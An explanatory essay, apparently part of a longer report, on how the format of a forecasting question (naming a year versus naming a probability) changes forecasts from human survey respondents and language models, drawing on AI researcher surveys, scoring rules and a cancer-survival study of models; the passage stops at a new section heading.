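# Do language models give consistent forecasts when the question format changes?

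## When do two questions ask for the same forecast?

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. There are several ways to ask a chat assistant built on such a model when an event will happen. A *fixed-year question* names a year and asks for the probability that the event happens by then, such as "What is the chance that people land on Mars by 2040?" A *fixed-probability question* names a probability and asks for the year by which the event reaches it, such as "By what year is there a 50% chance that people will have landed on Mars?" Other questions ask for a range of years, odds, or a word such as "unlikely". The *elicitation format* consists of the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the rest of the conversation.

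People who use a forecast usually see one number and never learn what another question format would have produced. The format matters when people make the forecasts. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes how they tend to place events later when they answer fixed-year questions. To look for the same pattern in language models, we first need to know which answers must agree and how closely. The requirement is strict for some pairs of questions and loose for others.

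### One curve, read in two directions

Let T be the time at which the event happens, in years from today, and let F(t) be the probability that it happens by time t. F can rise or stay level as t grows but can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2045. A fixed-year question asks for F(t) at a chosen t. A fixed-probability question asks for the inverse, Q(p), which is the earliest t at which F(t) reaches p. Statisticians call Q(p) a quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. If F is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the two must satisfy

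F(Q(p)) = p.

So a forecaster who gives 2041 as the median year should answer 50% when someone asks for the chance of the event by 2041.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in each year that it has not happened yet. The chance that it doesn't happen in t years is 0.95^t, so the chance that it does is F(t) = 1 − 0.95^t. After ten years, F is 40.1%. Adding the yearly chances is a common mistake, and the event is not certain to happen within twenty years. Solving for t gives Q(p) = ln(1 − p) / ln(0.95), which puts the median at 13.5 years. The assumption of a constant 5% chance determines all the answers below.

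| Fixed-year question | Answer | Fixed-probability question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years? | 40.1% | Years until a 10% chance? | 2.1 |
| Chance within 20 years? | 64.2% | Years until a 50% chance? | 13.5 |
| Chance within 50 years? | 92.3% | Years until a 90% chance? | 44.9 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) usually used these horizons and probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent saw only one of the two forms. The survey team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points so that it could average both kinds of answers together.

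The fitting step is needed because two answers about different points on the curve constrain each other only weakly. A forecaster can consistently give 40% within ten years and a median of thirty years if the curve climbs early and then stalls. But 40% within ten years and a median of eight years are inconsistent under any curve, since the cumulative probability would have to fall from 50% at year eight to 40% at year ten. Detecting an inconsistency short of such a reversal requires an assumption about the curve's shape, and some of the apparent gap may then come from that assumption. A cleaner test is to ask for the median year and then for the probability by that year, which should be 50%.

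Even this test needs some tolerance. If an event can happen only at a single vote in November 2028, and the chance that it passes is 60%, then F jumps from zero to 60% on that day. The earliest date with at least a 50% chance is the day of the vote, and the probability by that day is 60%, so the two answers are consistent even though the percentages differ. Where F has jumps, the rule weakens to F(Q(p)) ≥ p. Rounding can also cause a smaller mismatch. In the constant-chance example, a forecaster might round the median of 13.5 years to 14, where F is 51.2%, or to 15, where it is 53.7%. Rounding alone can therefore produce a gap of one to four percentage points between formats.

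Q(p) does not always exist, because many events may never happen, and F then levels off below 100%. Medical statisticians see this when a treatment permanently cures some patients. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write F as the share of patients who are not cured multiplied by an ordinary curve that does reach 100%. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, its timing follows the 5% curve above. Then F(t) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.95^t). The chance within ten years is 12.0%, the wait for a 10% chance is 7.9 years, and the chance never reaches 50%. The correct answer for the median is therefore "never". This amounts to setting T to infinity when the event never happens, as *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) does to turn the incomplete curve back into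 a proper distribution.

If a form accepts only a year, someone who thinks the event will probably never happen must invent a date, and that date will contradict their fixed-year answers. The gamma curve in the researcher survey has a related limit, because it always rises to 100% eventually. Fixed-year questions avoid the forced date, but a few of them will not show where the curve levels off. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn that a study that follows patients too briefly cannot distinguish those who are cured from those who will relapse late. Similarly, probabilities for the next 10, 20 and 50 years make it hard to tell "very late" from "never".

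### Exact equivalents and lookalikes

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, formally defines a forecasting question by its target, a time horizon or a rule for settling what happened, and the kind of output required. The forecaster answers from the information available at the time. Two questions ask for the same forecast when they have the same target, settling rule and available information, and arithmetic alone converts one output into the other.

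Some pairs of questions clearly ask for the same forecast. The probability that a bill passes and the probability that it does not must add up to 100%. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4 in favour, since odds are p / (1 − p). "By the end of 2035" and "before 1 January 2036" describe one deadline. F(t) and Q(p) also qualify, provided both questions define the event identically and the curve reaches p. If a forecaster's answers to such a pair conflict by more than rounding, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the outcome.

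Other pairs only look equivalent. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. But the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The change from "task" to "occupation" may not explain the whole gap, because the questions also differed in other ways. Grace and colleagues told only the respondents asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or a collapse of research funding could therefore have given both answers without contradicting themselves. The respondents asked about occupations also answered some preliminary questions that the others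 did not. They estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues do not know which difference produced the gap.

More can change unnoticed with a language model, because anything in the conversation could be information. A user's remark that he feels optimistic about a share price might reflect something he knows. An instruction to play a particular role can also matter. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear that answers given as a cautious insurer and as an eager investor should match. A fair comparison of formats holds all of this constant and varies only the form of the request.

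### Coherent, calibrated and right

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if all of them can belong to one probability distribution. For example, a forecaster who gives 70% to rain tomorrow must give 30% to no rain, so giving 40% would be incoherent. The standard argument against incoherent probabilities is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the forecaster's stated probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

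A forecaster who gives each of two rival candidates for one seat a 60% chance of winning should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the first candidate wins, and another 60 cents for the same ticket on the second. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20. At most one ticket can pay out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents if either candidate wins and the full $1.20 if a third does. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved, in Andrews's statement of the theorem, that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution could have produced all of them.

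The same trick shows when answers to the two kinds of timing question conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives 2034 as the median year, which means a 50% chance by 2034, but only a 40% chance by 2036. A bettor sells the forecaster a one-dollar ticket on "by 2034" for 50 cents and buys one on "by 2036" for 40 cents. Whenever the first ticket pays, so does the second. The bettor therefore gains at least 10 cents, and a dollar more if the event falls between the two dates.

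Philosophers have long argued over what a Dutch book proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, and that a friendly bookmaker could take the opposite side of every wager and give that person a sure gain. This dispute matters little for testing language models, because no money changes hands and the bets are used to find contradictions. The size of the guaranteed profit is one possible measure of how bad those contradictions are.

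Coherent forecasts can also be badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%, which is coherent but absurd. Similarly, suppose the event from the table really has a 5% chance each year, but a model answers every question as though the chance were 1%. Its answers in the two formats agree, since F(Q(p)) = p for every p, but its median is 69 years instead of 13.5.

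Judging forecasts requires comparing them with what happened. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster says 70% on ten occasions and the event happens on seven of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, at least in this small sample; if it happens on only four, the forecaster is overconfident. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

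A well-calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than a miscalibrated one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is miscalibrated, because the forecasts are too cautious, but scores 0.01, and most people would prefer this second forecaster.

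Fixed-probability answers need a different scoring rule because they are years rather than probabilities. Xu and colleagues name pinball loss as the usual choice for quantiles. It grows with the distance between the stated year and the actual one, at different rates for early and late events. For a 90% year, each year the event comes after the stated year adds nine times as much loss as each year it comes before. A model's Brier score on fixed-year questions and its pinball loss on fixed-probability questions are in different units, so comparing them will not show which format works better. Both also require waiting for the outcome, which takes a long time for a forecast about 2060, whereas coherence can be checked as soon as the model answers.

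### Getting a number out of a model

A *language model forecaster* is a language model, with or without search tools, that is asked for the probabilities of future events. The simplest method is to have the model write the probability as a number, which is called a *verbalised probability*. For example, Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about stock returns. They told it that it was a probabilistic forecaster, gave it sixty days of past returns, and required a reply with a single field containing a number between 0 and 1 to four decimal places.

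A second method takes the number from the model's internal probabilities. Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one, they compute a probability for every possible next token. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a study that collected both a written rating from 1 to 10 and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce those words, which depends on the text before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding prompt. The average token score went from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They tested five fairly small models on general-knowledge questions, not on forecasts, though the mechanism doesn't seem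 specific to general knowledge.

One can also ask the same model for a single outcome many times and count the answers. A model that puts 20% on its favourite outcome and less on every other may name the favourite nearly every time, so the favourite's share of the answers approaches 100%. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares repeated single choices with a written distribution from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, for the destinations of flights from Indianapolis. The single choices concentrated on a few airports, while the written distribution spread over many. The two formats asked different questions, because the model made each single choice by naming the most likely destination rather than by estimating how likely each one was.

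The most elaborate forecasting systems search before they answer. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model research the question independently. Each copy chooses its next query based on the results of the last one, and each produces a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies and runs further searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by the square root of three, which turns 60% into about 67%.

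Both parts of that design complicate a comparison of formats. A question that names 2040 may lead the search to different articles than a question that names no year, so the two answers would rest on different information. A correction that adjusts probabilities but not years would also make consistent answers disagree. If a model gives 2035 as the year by which an event has a 60% chance of happening, and separately gives a 60% chance that it happens by 2035, the correction would change the second answer but not the first. A clean experiment would use the same evidence for both questions and compare the answers before any correction.

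### Noise or format?

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a model gives 40% for one wording and 46% for another, the difference may be entirely random. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes how taking only one output per prompt exaggerates the prompt's effect, because random variation gets counted as part of it.

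Researchers can tell a format effect from random variation by asking the question several times in each format and comparing the gap between formats with the spread within them. If answers in each format have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the difference between one answer in each format has a standard deviation of about seven points, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. With ten independent answers in each format, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and a six-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

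How much a model's forecasts vary when the same question is repeated depends heavily on the set-up. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each of their stock questions five times, and 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, with about 96% of the variance between responses and very little between repeats. In both cases, the prompt contained all the material the model used. Forecasts from systems that search for information vary more, which Alur and colleagues attribute to missed information and poorly chosen base rates as well as randomness.

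*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the effect of format with random variation. Seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions, with the same probabilities described as either gains or losses, three times per version. In conversational prompts, the advice differed in 7.12% of comparisons between repeats of the same version and in 34.32% of comparisons between opposite versions, a gap too large for random variation to explain. The figures do not carry over to forecasts, because advice depends on attitudes to risk as well as probabilities, but the same design could be used to test forecasts.

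Averaging over runs reduces the random variation between them. Alur and colleagues improved their system's Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the mean of ten. But if the question format shifts all ten forecasts in the same direction, the mean shifts too, and the close agreement among the runs makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

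## How much does the format change human forecasts?

The main evidence about people comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has sent to AI researchers four times. The survey team gives a random half of the respondents fixed-year questions and the other half fixed-probability questions. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar opinions, so a large gap between their answers points to the format. The 2016 wave had 352 respondents, the 2022 wave 738 and the 2023 wave 2,778. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the results of a 2024 wave as still to come.

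### The gap for human-level AI

In its main question, AI Impacts (2022) asked two groups when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. One group estimated how many years it would take for the probability that such machines existed to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other group estimated the probability that they would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

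The group medians should be consistent with each other, just as one person's answers should. If half of the first group puts the 50% point at 40 years or sooner, then half of the second group should give at least a 50% chance by year 40. The 2016 survey allows this check because of a misprint. The team meant to ask about 50 years but asked about 40, which turned out to be the other group's median for a 50% chance. The fixed-year group's median for that date was only 30%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also has medians for several occupations, some of which fall on matching dates.

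| Event | Years from 2016 | Fixed-probability group | Fixed-year group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driving automatable | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driving automatable | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail sales automatable | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgery automatable | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgery automatable | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI research automatable | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Machines better at all tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% |

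The gap is zero for truck driving at ten years and as large as 40 percentage points elsewhere. In all the other rows, the fixed-year group expected the event later.

The 2023 wave produced the same pattern. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-year group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 34 years, while the fixed-probability group's reached it after 17. Both are shorter than the 37 years that the two formats combined gave in 2022, so opinion changed enough over that year to show in either format, but the gap between formats was still larger than the change.

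To get those combined figures, the survey team fits a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, minimising the squared errors in probability. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging the stated years would not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023, the fixed-probability group's median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 20 years, but its mean was 1,310 years.

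Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, criticised fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through all three points, and least-squares fitting often matches two well and the third poorly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the overall forecast barely changed. The fitting also cannot have created the gap between formats, because the gap appears in the raw answers. The fixed-probability group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the fixed-year group's median probability was 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

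The format is only one of several things that affect these forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a regression on the 2016 answers that controlled for respondents' gender, seniority, citations and region of undergraduate study. Fixed-probability respondents put human-level AI about 29% sooner than fixed-year respondents (uncertainty range about 1% to 49%). Respondents who had studied in North America expected a wait almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. Individuals differed even more. In the 2023 fixed-probability group, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years.

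### Narrow tasks and other topics

The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. In 36 cases, the fixed-probability group's median year matched one of the horizons in the fixed-year question, so the two groups' medians can be compared directly. The fixed-year group expected the achievement later in 24 of those cases, at the same time in six and sooner in six.

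| Probability named in the question | Comparisons | Fixed-year group later | Same | Fixed-year group sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

At the 50% mark, the gap between the two groups is inconsistent, and ties and reversals are common. In one reversal, the fixed-year group gave a 65% chance that a machine would transcribe speech as well as a typical person within ten years, while the fixed-probability group gave 50%. At the 90% mark, the gap is nearly always present and often wide. The fixed-probability group gave a 90% chance that a machine would fold laundry within ten years, while the fixed-year group gave 55%. For phone banking, the figures were 90% and 40%.

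These counts call for some caution because many respondents gave round numbers, which produces ties, and some tasks appear in the table more than once. Some of the medians also come from small groups, since as few as 24 people forecast a task and they were divided between the formats. Still, 14 cases against two is hard to attribute to chance.

Before surveying the researchers, AI Impacts tested its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Like the researchers, these workers gave later forecasts on most items when asked fixed-year questions, so the gap doesn't depend on expertise in AI. But the same team ran this pilot with questions on the same subject, and AI Impacts calls the evidence as a whole "modest".

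A survey by a different team, by contrast, found no significant difference between formats. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Here too, each respondent got one of the two formats. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and tested whether the median dates differed between formats (p = 0.882).

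The raw answers suggest that the format affected forecasts in that survey, though not the median date. Researchers in the fixed-probability group gave median years of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the first two points gives about 18% by 2034. Researchers in the fixed-year group gave 25% by 2034 and only 70% by 2100. Their curve starts higher and ends lower, so the two curves cross somewhere in the middle, and a test that compares only the middle would miss the difference. The public's answers show the same pattern.

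### Why the answers differ

In 1999, well before the AI surveys, the psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues showed a related effect. People who seem fairly well calibrated when they judge the probability of a given statement become badly overconfident when they have to give a range for the same quantity. Their ranges are so narrow that they miss the true value far too often. People answer a fixed-probability question about timing by giving the ends of such a range, and a fixed-year question by judging the probability of a given statement.

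Juslin and colleagues later offered an explanation based on small samples. Suppose someone thinks of four comparable inventions and remembers how long each took. To answer a fixed-year question about 20 years, this person can use the share of the four that arrived within 20 years. That share will often be wrong, but across random samples it equals the true share on average.

Now suppose the question asks for a year by which the invention is 90% likely. The natural answer is the longest of the four remembered times. But a fifth invention is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, so it has a 20% chance of taking longer than all the others, and the stated 90% year is really an 80% year. Likewise, the shortest of the four times may feel like a 10% year but is really a 20% year. The forecaster's curve is therefore too steep, starting too late and finishing too early, even though it is correct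 in the middle.

The sampling account fits the narrow tasks, where the gap is small at 50% and large at 90%, and it fits the survey on subjective experience. It fits the forecasts of human-level AI less well. If it were the full explanation, the fixed-year group should have given early dates higher probabilities than the fixed-probability group did. In 2023, the fixed-year group gave a 10% chance within ten years, while the fixed-probability group expected a 10% chance within five. The fixed-year answers were later at both ends, so something else must have shifted the whole curve.

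One possible explanation is that a fixed-probability question assumes the event will happen and asks only when, so respondents who start imagining dates may stop considering that it might never happen. Dreksler and colleagues note that their fixed-probability respondents could not answer "never", which may have made those forecasts too early. In their data, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. At least half of the public therefore gave it at most a 75% chance of ever happening, and could not consistently name a year by which the chance would reach 90%. Yet the median answer when the public was asked for that year was 2075.

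This can't explain the gap for laundry. The two groups differed by 35 points at ten years, but the fixed-year group put the chance of a laundry-folding machine within 50 years at 99%, so hardly anyone in that group thought it would never come.

Respondents may also take hints from the numbers in the question. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest that 10 years is a short wait and 50 a long one, while a question asking for the year by which an event is 90% likely supplies no dates. The AI surveys don't show whether this happens, but researchers could test it by varying the listed years and checking whether the implied curve moves with them.

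### Which format is more accurate?

For forecasts about AI, nobody has shown that either format is better. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two. Later waves of the survey do the same, with equal weights. At least one of the two sets of answers is biased, so the average would be the best estimate only if the biases happened to cancel.

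Results from experiments on other subjects differ, partly because the experiments measure different things. In 2008 the decision analysts Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared questions that fixed a value and asked for its probability with questions that fixed a probability and asked for the value. The fixed-value questions produced slightly but consistently more accurate answers, and fewer answers in an impossible order.

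Budescu was also on a later team that found an advantage for fixed probabilities. For a 2024 poster, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a date in the near future. In the fixed-probability format, participants gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the other format, they divided 100 percentage points among five ranges of the exchange rate.

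The poster measures reliability, the extent to which people who forecast well once do so again. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth with fixed probabilities, and 17% with fixed values. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for finding talented forecasters.

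This doesn't show that the forecasts were closer to the truth, because Zhu and colleagues scored each format with its own rule, and the two scores are in different units. Simulations in the same study suggest that the scoring contributes to the difference. When the outcome is unsurprising, scores for the fixed-value format bunch together, which makes good and bad forecasters hard to tell apart. When the outcome is very surprising, the only forecasters who get a perfect score are poor ones who bet heavily on an unlikely range and got lucky.

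The fixed-probability format also confused some participants. Their five values should have risen from the 5% point to the 95% point, but some people wrote them in reverse, and others wrote values that rose and then fell, as though they were drawing a bell curve. Values that rise and then fall make a forecast inconsistent even within a single answer.

The AI surveys are now old enough to compare some of their forecasts with what happened. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the researchers' median fixed-probability forecasts for the narrow tasks a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. This is only mild evidence against the fixed-year group's later dates, because that group's curves are also flatter, and stretching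 the dates can't reproduce them. The first ten-year horizon in the 2016 questions ended in mid-2026, so the fixed-year answers can now be scored directly. The sample would still be small, since it covers 32 tasks in one fast-moving field and a single surprise about AI progress affects many of them together.

### Tasks and occupations

The larger gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is a separate matter, because the two questions define the event differently. It has appeared in every published wave. The date for a 50% chance was later for occupations than for tasks by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

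If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents instead put occupations later, and the size of the gap depends on the timing format. In 2016, the fixed-probability medians were 40 years for tasks and 90 years for occupations, a little over double. Asked about the chance within 20 years, the fixed-year groups gave 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, a thousandfold difference.

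The differences in instructions and preliminary questions are one possible cause. Grace and colleagues watched people try out the questions and also suspect that respondents interpreted the two definitions differently. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

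Answers within the occupations block are also inconsistent. In 2016, respondents named an existing job they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and their median estimate was 100 years until there was an even chance that it would be. Their median for all jobs was 90 years. A job can't become automatable after all jobs have, so some respondents probably contradicted themselves on consecutive questions.

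Adamczewski recommends pooling the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one, partly because the press has reported the earlier date far more often. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling avoids favoring the earlier date, but it also mixes two events that respondents evidently saw as different. An experiment that changed one feature of the question at a time would be more informative than pooling the forecasts or choosing one of them.

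### Five per cent, or one in fifteen million

The largest format effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament it ran from June to October 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

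In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X". It first gave them examples of unlikely events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples. People who have just read that death by lightning is a 1 in 300,000 event have a reference point for "very unlikely" and may answer relative to it. A percentage box gives them different reference points, and many people fill it with a whole number. Testing percentages with the lightning example, and "1 in X" without examples, would show how much each change contributed.

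This result bears on AI Impacts' own surveys, in which the median AI researcher gives about a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Its *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that these researchers mean a tiny probability. A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also mistaken attempts to express tiny probabilities. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice such a mistake, gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the lower number is not necessarily more reliable.

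The argument about whole numbers is reasonable, but it assumes that people have a definite small probability in mind and then round it. Perhaps many of the graduates had no number in mind, and wrote either "5%" or "1 in 15 million" to mean "unlikely, but not impossible". If so, neither median measures their beliefs with any precision. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the format may affect their answers much less, but testing that would require giving them both formats.

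### The dispute over the expert panel

The format can also change after respondents answer, when someone writes up their forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it questions repeatedly about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In its write-up, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

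*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this. Its first complaint is that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Panelists who expected less than that had no option to choose, and the label "slow" might have persuaded them that they should expect at least that much progress.

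One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the question had asked which scenario would *best match* events, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, and that some panelists had said the slow scenario had already happened. But the author agreed that the report should have included the words "best match". The critic answered that a panel's sophistication doesn't protect it from anchoring, and that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The second point seems right. The institute's researcher said that the panel would include tests of framing.

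A second, more serious complaint, added later, was that the panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. The institute chose this question so that it could eventually score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree about how fast AI progressed. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate polling at 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

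Suppose one panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% otherwise. The share this panelist should expect is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A second panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks 24% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. Both should answer 24%, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

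The results were at first defended as probabilities on the grounds that a whole panel's judgement is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the results correctly, but the probabilities that panelists would have given if asked remain unknown. For a later wave, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking panelists for their timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

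## Do models show the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions?

Nobody has published a measurement of this gap. As of early December 2026, only one study appears to have asked the same models both kinds of question about the same events, and it compared the answers with what happened rather than with each other. So we don't know whether language models place events later when the question names the year, as AI Impacts (2017) noticed people do. Several other experiments provide less direct evidence.

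### Cancer survival, asked both ways

Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, gave nine OpenAI models short descriptions of cancer patients, including details such as age, disease stage and where the cancer had spread. One prompt asked for the patient's median survival time in days, a fixed-probability question at 50%. Another asked for the probability that the patient would still be alive at six-month intervals from today to ten years ahead. Subtracting each probability from 100% gives the chance of death by that date, so this prompt amounts to a list of fixed-year questions.

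Zambrano Chaves and colleagues charted each format's answers separately against the patients' real survival, but did not report how far the two answers for the same patient differed. Similar accuracy in both formats wouldn't show that the answers agree, because they could underestimate survival in one format and overestimate it by the same amount in the other. The two sets of answers should be easy to compare. If a model gives a patient a median survival of 913 days, or two and a half years, it should also give that patient a 50% chance of being alive after two and a half years. The test set held about 23,000 patients, and since everyone dies eventually, "never" is not a possible answer.

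Anyone with the saved answers could calculate the gap, but they would have to allow for other differences between the prompts. The survival curve prompt told the models to explain their thinking first, while the median prompt required only a number. Five of the nine models reason before answering in either case. The other four probably gave the number of days without reasoning, so a gap in their answers might come from that rather than from the format. The curve also stops at ten years, so it has no median for the many patients with early breast cancer who are more likely than not to live longer than that.

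Using the median of each curve rather than the average would also be important. Under a constant risk of death, the average survival time is 44% longer than the median, because a few people live very long. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues summarise each curve by its expected survival time, which is the average. Comparing that with the stated median would show a large gap even if the answers were perfectly consistent.

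The main results use survival curves from GPT-5.6-Sol, which did fairly well. On prostate cancer in a public dataset, its average error was 5.5 years, against 6.6 years for a statistical model trained on similar patients. It was worse at judging which of two patients would die sooner, and its curves failed a statistical test of calibration for all five cancers in both datasets.

The errors grew as the horizon lengthened. Part of this is unavoidable, because every patient is alive at the start, so forecasts begin with no error. The statistical model's errors grew too, which suggests that distant survival is harder to predict. But the statistical model overestimated survival for some groups and underestimated it for others, while GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated it for nearly all of them, and by more at longer horizons. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues do not isolate the cause. GPT-5.6-Sol may have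 relied on published ten-year survival rates, which describe people diagnosed at least ten years earlier, before the newest treatments.

This pessimism makes the missing comparison more interesting. If it did not affect the models' answers in days, their fixed-year answers would imply earlier deaths than their fixed-probability answers, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

Random variation would probably not hide a gap of a year or more. GPT-5.6-Sol's estimate of a patient's average survival within the ten-year window had a typical standard deviation of 0.23 years over three repeats with the public dataset. That figure comes from the curves, and the answers in days may vary more.

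Even a close match on cancer survival would be weak evidence about other forecasts. Doctors and medical papers quote both five-year survival rates and median survival times, so a model may have learned both numbers for a given cancer and stage, but most future events have no such pair of published numbers.

### Quantities that can only grow

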